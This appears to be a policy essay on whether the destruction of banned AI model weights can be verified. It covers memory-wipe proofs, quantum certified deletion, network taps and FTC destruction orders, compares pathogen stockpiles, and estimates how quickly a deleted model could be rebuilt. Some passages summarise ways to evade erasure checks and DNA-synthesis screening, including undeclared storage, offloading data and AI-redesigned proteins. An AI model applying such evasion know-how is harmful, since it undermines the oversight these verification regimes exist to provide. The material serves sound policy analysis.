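The proof works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has. If a server has 20 terabytes of storage but only 16 are declared, the other four can hold three copies of Large 4 at 8 bits per weight. The spare cells in solid-state drives create the same problem even without a false declaration. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for MIRI, lists evasion using leftover flash memory as an open research question.

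The proof also assumes that no other device helps. Otherwise, the server could pass the random data to a second machine, which would store it and supply the answers. The simplest precaution is to unplug every cable except the inspector's. The inspector can also time the replies because, by Cankaya's figures, a server can read its own working memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds but takes one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

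Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small devices. The largest had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a petabyte is more than two billion times larger. The protocols took several seconds on slow devices. The researchers also note that the protocols are meant to remove malicious software, not to defeat advanced forensic recovery. Inspectors who worried that a laboratory could recover old data would still have to purge or destroy the drives.

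### Tests on AI hardware

Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has been adapting the method to AI servers. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* says that a rack of servers may have 500 terabytes to fill, and that sending that much data over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. To avoid this delay, the inspector sends only a short starting number, which the server uses to compute the filler data.

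A dishonest server could then keep the starting number, leave the model in place and compute pieces of filler only when asked. The firm guards against this by making each piece depend on earlier ones:

piece *n* = hash of (*n* and the earlier pieces linked to it)

To recreate a missing piece, the server has to recreate the pieces that the missing one depends on. In the firm's design for working memory, this takes at least 65,536 hashes. The server has one millisecond to answer, and the processor the firm tested can compute only about 40,900 hashes in that time. A server with a processor 1.6 times as fast could recreate the piece in time, so the inspector would need to know what hardware was available or set a shorter time limit. The firm thinks a shorter limit is realistic because data-centre networks have delays of only microseconds.

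The inspector asks for pieces from random locations. If a developer kept one 8-bit copy of Large 4 in a petabyte of storage, each request would have about a 1 in 900 chance of landing on it. About 4,100 requests would give the inspector a 99 per cent chance of catching the developer. Reaching the same chance for the smallest compressed version would take about 20,000 requests.

Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one unit of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Drives take much longer to wipe. The firm's one-terabyte test drive had an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 mebibytes a second. At that rate, filling 15 terabytes could take more than a day. These estimates come from small experiments, and the firm has corrected an earlier set that left out part of the security requirement.

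Inspectors would also have to wipe every connected device at the same time, or the developer could move the model from one device to another ahead of the test. The wiping program itself needs some memory, which Amodo expects to reduce to less than a gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) per system. That is too little for a large model, but the 4,500 machines in the earlier illustration would together have up to 4.8 terabytes left unwiped, enough for four 8-bit copies of Large 4 split into pieces. Inspectors could clear anything left in working memory by cutting the power as soon as the test ended.

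A server might fail the test because of a faulty memory chip. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, and recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate faults. A developer might also refuse the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

For a single destruction order, melting the drives is simpler and more convincing than wiping memory. Wiping is more useful if the developer will keep its servers and inspectors need to check repeatedly that nothing undeclared remains on them.

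### Certified deletion

Quantum physics can address the copying problem, but only for data that the holder has never been able to read. Broadbent and Islam compare the method to a government giving a custodian a locked safe without the key. If the government gets the safe back unopened, the custodian can't read the contents even if the key later becomes public. A custodian could copy an ordinary encrypted file before returning it, but the quantum method prevents this because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state.

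In this scheme, the government sends the custodian a series of particles, each carrying a random bit. It prepares each particle in one of two ways and keeps its choice secret. Measuring a particle in the matching way reveals its bit, while measuring it the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit. The government uses the bits from the particles prepared one way to scramble the message and keeps the bits from the rest as a check.

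To delete the message, the custodian measures every particle in the way that suits the check group and reports the results. This destroys the bits needed to unscramble the message. The government compares the results for the check group with its own record. If the custodian had measured every particle the other way to save the message, its results for the check group would be random, and with 100 check bits, its chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 10^30. Broadbent and Islam prove that other ways of cheating fail too.

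The government must not release the key until it receives those results. Anyone with both the particles and the key could read the message without disturbing the particles, then produce a valid certificate. Certified deletion therefore can't help with a developer that already has its weights as an ordinary file, or that has decrypted them to run the model.

This method might suit a custodian holding a frozen model. The government could encrypt the weights normally and store only the 256-bit key in quantum form, which would need far fewer particles but would also rely on the ordinary encryption. Even then, the custodian would have to keep the particles undisturbed throughout the freeze, possibly for years, and existing quantum memories cannot preserve them for nearly that long.

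Researchers have removed some of the scheme's other limitations. The original can use each key only once and needs a key at least as long as the message, according to *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026). *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) describes versions with reusable keys and one that needs only ordinary communication between the parties. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) adds a digital signature so anyone can check the certificate, which would help if several governments had to accept it. But none of these schemes can certify the deletion of an ordinary file that its holder can already read.

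### Recording what leaves the building

Inspectors can't tell from a file whether somebody copied it, but they could monitor a data centre for copying from the day training begins. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device called a network tap on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute hashes of all the traffic. In Cankaya's version, inspectors receive the hashes and the developer stores the traffic itself.

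The inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the developer must submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks whether the traffic was permitted without showing the data to the inspectors. If a chosen hash came from traffic containing a copy of the weights, the developer would have to submit that traffic or fail to produce a match. The proposal also includes a gateway to remove hidden signals that the hashes would not reveal.

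The taps would not detect somebody carrying a drive out of the building, so the site would also need guards and searches. The taps would also miss copies made before they were installed, so they could not provide a full record for any model that already exists.

Recording a 10-gigabit link running at full capacity for three years would produce an archive of about 118 petabytes. If the developer had ever sent the weights over that link for a legitimate reason, the archive would contain a copy of the model. Inspectors would have to finish checking the archive and then have it destroyed too.

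### Models that regulators have ordered destroyed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models. One such order was part of a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which had used photos from its Ever storage app to develop face recognition. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy to an earlier case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Previous settlements with Google and Facebook had let them keep algorithms built with improperly obtained data. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal.

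The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model developed even partly from its users' biometric information. The company then had to confirm the destruction in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep a model that another law required it to preserve, for instance as evidence, but it had to explain why, and then confirm the model's destruction within 30 days of that duty ending.

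Everalbum also had to file a sworn compliance report after a year. The FTC could demand further reports and records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to talk, and have its staff pose as customers. But the order did not require the company to list its copies or let anyone watch it erase them. It also did not specify how to erase a model, so ordinary deletion might have been enough to comply.

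The FTC told a privacy group that it would make the compliance report public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. It is unclear whether anyone independently checked that the models had been deleted.

The FTC later ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with children's data. It also ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to destroy algorithms built with images from its face recognition system. Rite Aid had to tell outside companies to delete theirs too, which at least addresses copies that a company has sent elsewhere.

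A sworn statement gives an executive a personal reason to make sure the company has complied, and an employee who knows the statement is false can report it. But an executive who doesn't know about an old backup can honestly sign a false statement. A sworn statement from a state's officials would reassure a rival government much less, because no independent court could punish the officials for lying.

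### What an inspector could certify

An inspector could truthfully certify several facts about a destroyed model, provided the certificate stated the evidence and its limits.

| Statement | Evidence | Could an inspector certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| These files were copies of the banned model | The inspector computed their hashes and tested how the model behaved | Yes |
| These drives no longer contain the model | The inspector watched somebody melt them | Yes |
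| These working servers no longer contain the model | The servers passed a proof of secure erasure | Yes, if their memory size is known and nothing outside helped them |
| Nobody sent out a copy over the network after a given date | Taps covered every connection from that date | Yes, with a stated chance of error |
| The developer knows of no other copy | Staff gave sworn statements and interviews | Only that they said so |
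| No other copy exists | No test can establish this | No |

Baker and colleagues think interviews would be relatively simple to arrange but are unsure how effective they would be, because accomplices may lie convincingly. Inspectors could still compare what different employees say about backups, contractors and retired machines, then check those accounts against the logs.

The certificate would be most informative for a model that was trained in a guarded building with monitored communications and never sent elsewhere. An inspector could then describe the model's whole history and estimate the chance that a copy had leaked. For a published model such as Mistral's Large 4, an inspector could certify only that the company had erased its own copies.

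## Pathogens that can be remade from records

Biological agents share features with both chemical weapons and model weights. A vial of bacteria is a physical object, and an inspector can watch someone burn it. But the bacteria can multiply, and a laboratory can store their full genetic sequence as text. A government can therefore destroy every vial it has and still keep instructions for making more.

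An army that destroys all but a millionth of its nerve agent has to manufacture almost all of it again to restore the stockpile. If it did the same with bacteria, it could regrow the stockpile from what was left. It would need fermenters, nutrients and time to process the result, but not to find the organism again.

Weapons programmes keep seed stocks, small samples from which they start each batch. Finding tonnes of anthrax would prove that a state had a weapons programme, but eliminating the programme's anthrax means also finding the seed stock, which could be one tube in a freezer. A vaccine laboratory might have an identical tube for good reasons, so inspectors also have to establish what the holder wants it for.

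The smallpox genome is about 186,000 letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole sequence fits in about 47 kilobytes. The weights of Mistral Large 4, stored at 8 bits each, take up more than 20 million times as much space. Scientists published complete smallpox genomes in the 1990s, and nobody can withdraw them now.

### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, three years after the last natural case, in Somalia, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. The disease had killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. In the mid-1980s, WHO gathered all known stocks of the virus in two laboratories. The stocks are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

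WHO planned to destroy both smallpox collections in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, has been postponing the decision since.

| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them until 2002 for research |
| 2002 | Keep them longer, but still temporarily |
| 2007 | Review the research in 2010 |
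| 2011 | Reaffirm the aim of destroying them, and discuss a date in three years |
| 2016 | Discuss the matter again in 2019 |
| 2024 | Keep them, and review the decision by 2029 |

In 2011, the United States and Russia led the campaign to keep the smallpox virus, while Iran led the countries that wanted to destroy it, according to a summary of press reports by KFF, an American health policy organisation. The United States and Russia had an interest in the outcome because they held the stocks. According to Ken Alibek, the Soviet Union had produced smallpox for a secret weapons programme.

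The main argument for keeping the smallpox virus is that researchers need it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic methods. Opponents reply that the published genomes are enough for much of this work and that manufacturers can make vaccines without the virus. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) reports that a review commissioned by WHO in 2010 found no essential public health purpose for the stocks.

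WHO's advisers were less sure in 2018. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most saw no need for live virus in developing safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved. They disagreed about diagnostic tests, and most thought that developing antiviral drugs still required live virus. The United States had just approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, and the advisers wanted a second that worked differently. American regulators approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021. But in November 2024 the advisers recommended developing more drugs, according to WHO (2025). They also pointed to benefits for treating and preventing mpox, a related disease.

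These research aims are reasonable, but they show how temporary custody can become permanent. The Assembly first set a date for destruction, then made it depend on research results and member states' agreement. Researchers can usually think of another useful experiment, and the two states with the virus can withhold their agreement. A law that let a developer keep one copy of a banned model for research could guard against this by requiring destruction on a fixed date unless a body independent of the developer voted for an extension.

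In June 2014, staff at a US government facility in Maryland found 16 old vials labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it. Six contained live virus that had been freeze-dried in the 1950s. The vials had remained in the United States, one of the two countries that had campaigned to keep the virus, for about 30 years after WHO collected all known stocks. The CDC sequenced the samples, which included a previously unrecorded strain, then destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

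Both sides of the debate can use this discovery. If other forgotten vials exist, destroying the two official collections would not make the virus extinct, and researchers may still need to prepare for an outbreak. But the discovery also shows how badly laboratories can keep track of dangerous material, which is a reason to have less of it.

By 2026, the position had barely changed. WHO's advisers unanimously recommended keeping the virus, and the Assembly endorsed the recommendation (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*). The United States left WHO on 22 January and stopped taking part in its committees (Goodman, 2026, *Trump administration completes US’ split from the World Health Organization*). Even so, the CDC let WHO's inspectors into its smallpox laboratory that spring, and they found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). The inspectors check the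 safety and security of the declared laboratory, so they can't rule out another forgotten vial in a different building.

### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, a viral disease that could kill entire herds of cattle, is the only disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated. When its eradication became official in 2011, more than 40 laboratories in 36 countries still had samples of the virus. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health approved a small group of secure laboratories to hold the virus and encouraged the others to send their samples there.

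The Pirbright Institute in England, one of the approved laboratories, had most of the world's laboratory samples, according to BBC News' *Largest world stock of animal-killing virus destroyed by UK lab*. Pirbright led a project called Sequence and Destroy, in which its scientists recorded the genome of each distinct sample and then destroyed the sample. In one round in February 2018, they disinfected, steam-sterilised and incinerated 286 vials.

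The Pirbright Institute destroyed the last of its rinderpest virus archive, more than 3,000 samples in total, on 14 June 2019, according to its *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019). A minimal number were kept for reference, and some other laboratories still had the virus.

The scientists saved 121 complete genomes and two that were nearly complete. When they compared the sequences, they found evidence that rinderpest had entered sub-Saharan Africa only once and then spread. They therefore kept much of the collection's scientific value without keeping the live virus.

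Michael Baron, a rinderpest expert at Pirbright, said the biggest risk was an accidental escape from a laboratory. Sequence and Destroy deals well with that risk, because a stored genome sequence can't infect anyone. It does much less to stop someone from deliberately recreating the virus, and publishing more genomes may make that slightly easier.

A government could not use the same method on an AI model, because a complete record of the weights is a copy of the model. It could keep the results of safety tests, a history of the model's use and the file's hash, which nobody could turn back into the weights. An archive of the model's answers would need more care, since a developer could train a student model on a large enough collection.

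### Horsepox

In January 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in the journal PLOS ONE that they had made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, using a genome sequence that other scientists had published. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that has probably disappeared from nature and is not known to cause serious disease in people. Noyce and Evans worked at the University of Alberta, and Lederman headed a company that hoped to use the virus as a vaccine.

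Evans had told WHO's advisers about the work in 2016. Scientists argued over whether a journal should publish it. Critics said the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, and that the vaccine was a weak justification because a safer one already existed. Supporters replied that scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, so the principle was already known, and that governments needed to know what had become possible. PLOS ONE's reviewers of potentially dangerous research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

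The supporters were right that the result was predictable. An expert group advising WHO had concluded in 2015 that synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. Still, a successful experiment can show others that the approach works, and a published method can save them from repeating mistakes. A journal could have reported the result without the details, though other scientists would then have found it harder to check.

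Horsepox shows that the destruction of a virus can become reversible years later. If WHO had destroyed the smallpox collections in 1993, nobody at the time could have remade the virus from its sequence. By 2018, it was no longer safe to assume that nobody could, even though the sequence was the same.

This weakens both sides of the smallpox debate. Destroying the stocks achieves less if a skilled laboratory could make the virus again, and keeping them is less necessary because governments could have scientists recreate it if they badly needed it. The best remaining argument for destruction is probably that a laboratory cannot accidentally release a virus it doesn't have, which is the argument Pirbright acted on.

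### Project Coast

South Africa's apartheid government kept its records for different reasons. From 1981 to 1993, its military ran Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme led by Wouter Basson, a military doctor. *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould, 2005) lists the project's aims as new incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for troops in Angola.

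Officials later said that the military had copied the programme's technical records onto optical discs, which the state kept, and had then destroyed the agents. No international inspectors watched the destruction, so outsiders had to rely largely on the accounts of the people involved.

There were reasons to doubt that account. When police arrested Basson in January 1997, they found trunks of programme documents that an associate had been storing, so the official discs were not the only surviving records. In 2003, the Washington Post reported that a former director of the programme's biological laboratory had kept bacterial cultures and offered a collection to the US government, so the programme's organisms could apparently be obtained without the discs.

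A new government can have good reasons to keep weapons records. Prosecutors may need them as evidence, doctors may need to know what victims were exposed to, and investigators can use them to look for missing stock. But the discs also preserved 12 years of work. An official could confirm that they were still in a safe without knowing whether somebody had copied them, just as an inspector cannot tell from a model file whether another copy exists.

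A ban could reduce this risk by separating the two kinds of record. Orders, payments, names and delivery dates help investigators without explaining how to make a weapon, so a state could keep them under ordinary security. After independent experts had reviewed the technical instructions, the state could destroy them or keep only the parts that doctors and courts need.

### From a genome to a virus

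Recreating a virus is difficult even with its genome. Scientists have recovered smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile about 500 years ago, but Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) points out that recreating the virus would take deliberate laboratory work. Someone would need DNA, equipment, living cells and practical skills, including some that people learn by doing laboratory work rather than by reading papers. The work could fail, and it could infect the person doing it.

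For a well-equipped laboratory, though, the delay can be short. WHO's advisers noted that scientists in one country had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its genome before that country reported its first case. The advisers regarded this as a benefit because it sped up work on tests and vaccines.

Running a model from its weights takes much less equipment and skill than remaking a pathogen from its genome. Anyone with the weight file, a suitable machine and free software can run the model within hours, and it will perform exactly as it did for its developer. A copied weight file is therefore closer to a live seed stock than to a genome, though it can be copied without the laboratory needed to grow a culture. A genome is more like the recipe for training a model, because someone with the recipe still needs expensive equipment and skilled people.

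Governments can also prepare for a virus that survives a ban. In 2019, WHO estimated that countries had 600 million to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine. No single countermeasure would protect people from everything a dangerous general-purpose model could do, though companies could fix the software flaws it was known to exploit.

### Controlling who can make the virus

Since governments cannot recall a published genome, they have tried to control the physical steps needed to make a pathogen from it. WHO forbids any attempt to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and it bars laboratories other than the two official ones from holding more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome as physical DNA. The limit lets researchers study individual genes, but five laboratories could each hold a different fifth, so somebody has to track their combined holdings. WHO's rules are recommendations that countries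 are meant to adopt into their own guidelines or laws.

Limiting the number of holders has mostly worked for the known stocks. Two smallpox laboratories are easier to inspect every two years than dozens would be, and rinderpest is now in far fewer places than it was in 2011. But the method applies only to samples somebody knows about, as the Maryland vials show.

Most researchers who need synthetic DNA order it from a company, which can screen the order before making the DNA. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Most providers belong to an industry group that commits them to both checks, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

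The United States has never made these checks a general legal requirement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first official guidance, which was voluntary, to 2010. In April 2024, the White House required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from providers that met its screening rules. The US health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the rules also covered benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA.

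An executive order of 5 May 2025 told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, by early August 2025. In July 2026, Congress's research service could not establish that they had done so (Legis1, 2026). Scientists and AI developers have asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory (GEN, *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*).

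Tests suggest that voluntary screening is unreliable. In a study released in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple methods to avoid detection while ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped the DNA. Assembling the fragments into a working virus would have taken considerable skill, but the companies were supposed to notice this kind of order.

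Even much better screening would leave a gap if providers worked separately. Suppose each of 38 companies had a 90 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous order, independently of the others. The chance that all would refuse is 0.9^38, or about 2 per cent, so a customer who tried them all would almost certainly find one that accepted. Companies could close much of this gap by reporting suspicious orders to one another or to the police, because each attempt would then make the next one riskier for the customer.

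AI has also made screening harder. In a study published in Science in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing tens of thousands of variants on a computer. Some would probably have kept their function despite their changed sequences, and screening software missed many of them. After the software makers updated their programs, these caught on average 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not confirm how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous.

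The same difficulty affects lists of banned model files, since a holder can change a file's hash without changing what the model does. The Microsoft result is fairly encouraging because the software improved once its makers knew about the weakness. But the software only helps when a customer has to send a sequence to a company that runs it. Cloud companies could similarly screen the models that customers load onto rented chips, but someone who already has the weights and owns a suitable machine doesn't need to rent chips.

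## Rebuilding a model after its weights are destroyed

Even if a government had every copy of a model's weights destroyed, the developer's engineers would still know how they made the model and could train an equally capable one a few years later. The harder it would be to train the model again, the more the destruction would achieve.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

In 2000, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that the principle of irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament, but they did not define the term. Disarmament researchers usually treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how a bomb works. A state that takes the warheads off its missiles can put them back fairly quickly. If it also gives up its plutonium and the reactors that produced it, rebuilding could take years, cost far more and be much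 harder to hide.

Arms control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to regain a banned weapon after deciding to do so. How early other governments can detect the effort matters as much as the total time, because they can respond only once they notice it. If breakout takes two years and the first sign appears in the twenty-third month, they have at most two months to respond.

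Nuclear inspectors have a mixed record of detecting secret weapons programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures by the strongest inspection systems. An earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Other governments discovered the programmes this system missed, or the states running them abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. It probably helped that bomb material takes years to make, whereas retraining a destroyed model may take much less time.

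### What the chemical treaty did about factories

A state that destroyed its chemical weapons but kept the factories could have rebuilt its stockpile. The CWC therefore required members to stop production immediately, close their weapons plants within 90 days, and then destroy or convert them.

The treaty could not do the same to the ordinary chemical industry, which makes many of the same ingredients. Members instead declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, such as those that make more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year. The OPCW inspects some of the declared plants. When the last declared stockpile was gone, OPCW's director-general said that preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging would remain a priority.

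Former weapons factories can also need monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile production sites. Inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and could X-ray some of these vehicles.

A data centre that trained a banned model is more like a civilian chemical works than a sarin plant, because the same chips can train a lawful model or run one that answers a hospital's questions. Inspectors would have no specialised equipment to destroy, so a government would have to either supervise the chips or give them up.

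### Whether the skills would fade

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented. They had interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that the work relied partly on tacit knowledge, skills learned through practice that cannot be fully written down. If the designers retired without training successors, a state that wanted the bomb back would have to rediscover some of those skills, even if it still had the documents. The Soviet Union took years to build its first bomb despite having detailed information from spies, but this is imperfect evidence because making the plutonium took much of that time.

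Training large models also involves some tacit knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Only people who have worked on large runs learn which improvements fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that probably only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. If a ban stopped large runs for 20 years, some of that experience would disappear.

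But engineers record much of their know-how in code, which others can run without fully understanding it. METR (2026), an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record came with its code, so newcomers could start from the latest version.

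Most of the improvement came from knowledge that was already public. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries, a threefold gain to ideas they adapted, and only a 1.6-fold gain to ideas they invented (these gains multiply). A person and an AI system share credit for four of the records. Skills are therefore likely to fade more slowly in AI than in bomb design, especially if a ban leaves existing models available to help.

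### What a developer could start from

A developer that has erased its weights may still have most of what it used to make them.

| What remains | What it saves a rebuilder | What a ban could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | Engineering work | The company's private code, but not published methods |
| Cleaned training data | Collecting and filtering text | The company's collection, but not the web pages it came from |
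| Experiment logs | Repeating mistakes | Official copies, though an engineer could easily hide others |
| Staff | Learning how to manage a large run | Their future work, through interviews and limits on employment |
| Chips | Buying or making hardware | Most large groups of chips |
| Saved answers from the old model | Some of the training | The company's logs, but few of its customers' copies |

The data is the hardest of these files to hide. Ten trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, nearly 40 times as much as Mistral Large 4. Logs are far smaller but may be more useful than their size suggests. METR notes that its contest records show only the ideas that worked, while a company's own logs also include those that failed.

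Saved answers are useful because developers can use them for distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. For each token, the teacher can supply the probability it gave to every alternative, so the student learns which ones were nearly as good. A developer who has only the finished answers can train the student on them as ordinary text, which provides less information but still shows how the teacher handles each task.

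Training a student model can take much less computing than training its teacher. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 40 per cent fewer weights and about 3 per cent of the training computing. The 3 per cent excludes the computing already used to train the teacher.

AI developers have accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from its models. Epoch AI thinks distillation might help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less computing power.

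Once the teacher is gone, a rebuilder could use only those of its answers that somebody had saved. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 gigabytes, less than half a per cent of the size of Large 4. A ban could forbid training on them, but inspectors would find such a file even harder to locate than the weights. The rebuilder could also use a different model as the teacher, if one were still legally in service.

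No ban can remove the knowledge that the model was possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, suggests that followers catch up quickly partly because they know the goal can be reached and may know roughly how to reach it.

### How quickly the cost falls

Better training methods and data reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If the cost falls by the same factor, *a*, every year, then:

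cost after *t* years = starting cost ÷ *a*^*t*

Published estimates of *a* vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 3 a year, and MIRI's treaty proposal uses it. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6, while Scher's median is 16. For a model that cost $100 million to train:

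| Yearly factor | Cost after one year | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $33 million | $410,000 |
| 6 | $17 million | $13,000 |
| 16 | $6.3 million | $95 |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of five after one year and by more than 4,000 after five years. A modest disagreement about the rate therefore leads to disagreement about whether rebuilding the model would take a company or just one person with few resources.

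### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the difference comes from what researchers count. The study that found a factor of 3 covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements from later stages. He also measured catch-up, or how soon somebody can match an existing model with less computing. Other researchers study how much the most advanced models gain from better methods. Catch-up is the relevant measure for rebuilding, so anyone designing a ban should probably plan for a factor higher than 3.

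But the evidence for the faster rates is weak. Developers often do not publish how much computing they used, and a trend may be based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computing. Extrapolating from that pair would give an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million, times a year. Scher's own results range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, depending on the level of ability.

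A critic commenting on Scher's post blamed the high average on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and his weighted average fell from 57 to 44, so the critic withdrew that claim but still doubted the method. Scher estimates 20 for catch-up overall, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's essay suggests 10, with a range from 2 to 50.

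Newer models may also do better on standard tests partly because their developers trained them for those tests, which would make costs appear to have fallen faster than they did.

The benefit of a better design can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured algorithmic progress may therefore have come from companies using more computing, which increased the benefit of a few old ideas. However, the paper extrapolates from tiny experiments to runs at least 100,000 times larger.

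Several estimates are close together, at a factor of 3 to 4 a year, but they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an estimate for training, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the price of running models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of tasks that models can complete, but a key step relies on only two model families.

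### The price of GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 is a real case to compare with the formula. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, has repeatedly trained equivalent models and published the cost. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, a Karpathy post quoted in Willison (2026), and the documentation for Karpathy's free training program, *nanochat*.

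| Date | Hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| 2024 | 8 NVIDIA H100 chips | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | 8 NVIDIA H100 chips | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 NVIDIA H100 chips | 2 hours | $48 |

Karpathy calculates that the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year up to January 2026. Over the same seven years, a threefold annual fall would have brought it down to $20, a sixfold fall to 15 cents, and a 16-fold fall to about a sixtieth of a cent. The actual fall was slower than all three, even though it includes the effect of cheaper and faster hardware, which the formula leaves out. METR cites two analyses that estimate the number of operations alone fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

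GPT-2 may be a poor guide to large models, because some improvements save more in larger runs. The pace also increased. The cost fell 64-fold in the first five years, then ninefold in less than two, while hobbyists were competing to train small models faster. Progress depends on how many people work on a problem, and a secret team rebuilding a banned model would have fewer. But the last improvement in the table came from switching to a better public dataset, which shows how much a rebuilder can gain from other people's work.

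The 2026 versions had to beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests, but their weights are unrelated to GPT-2's. A ban that identified models by the hashes of their weights or by descent from a banned model would not cover a rebuilt model.

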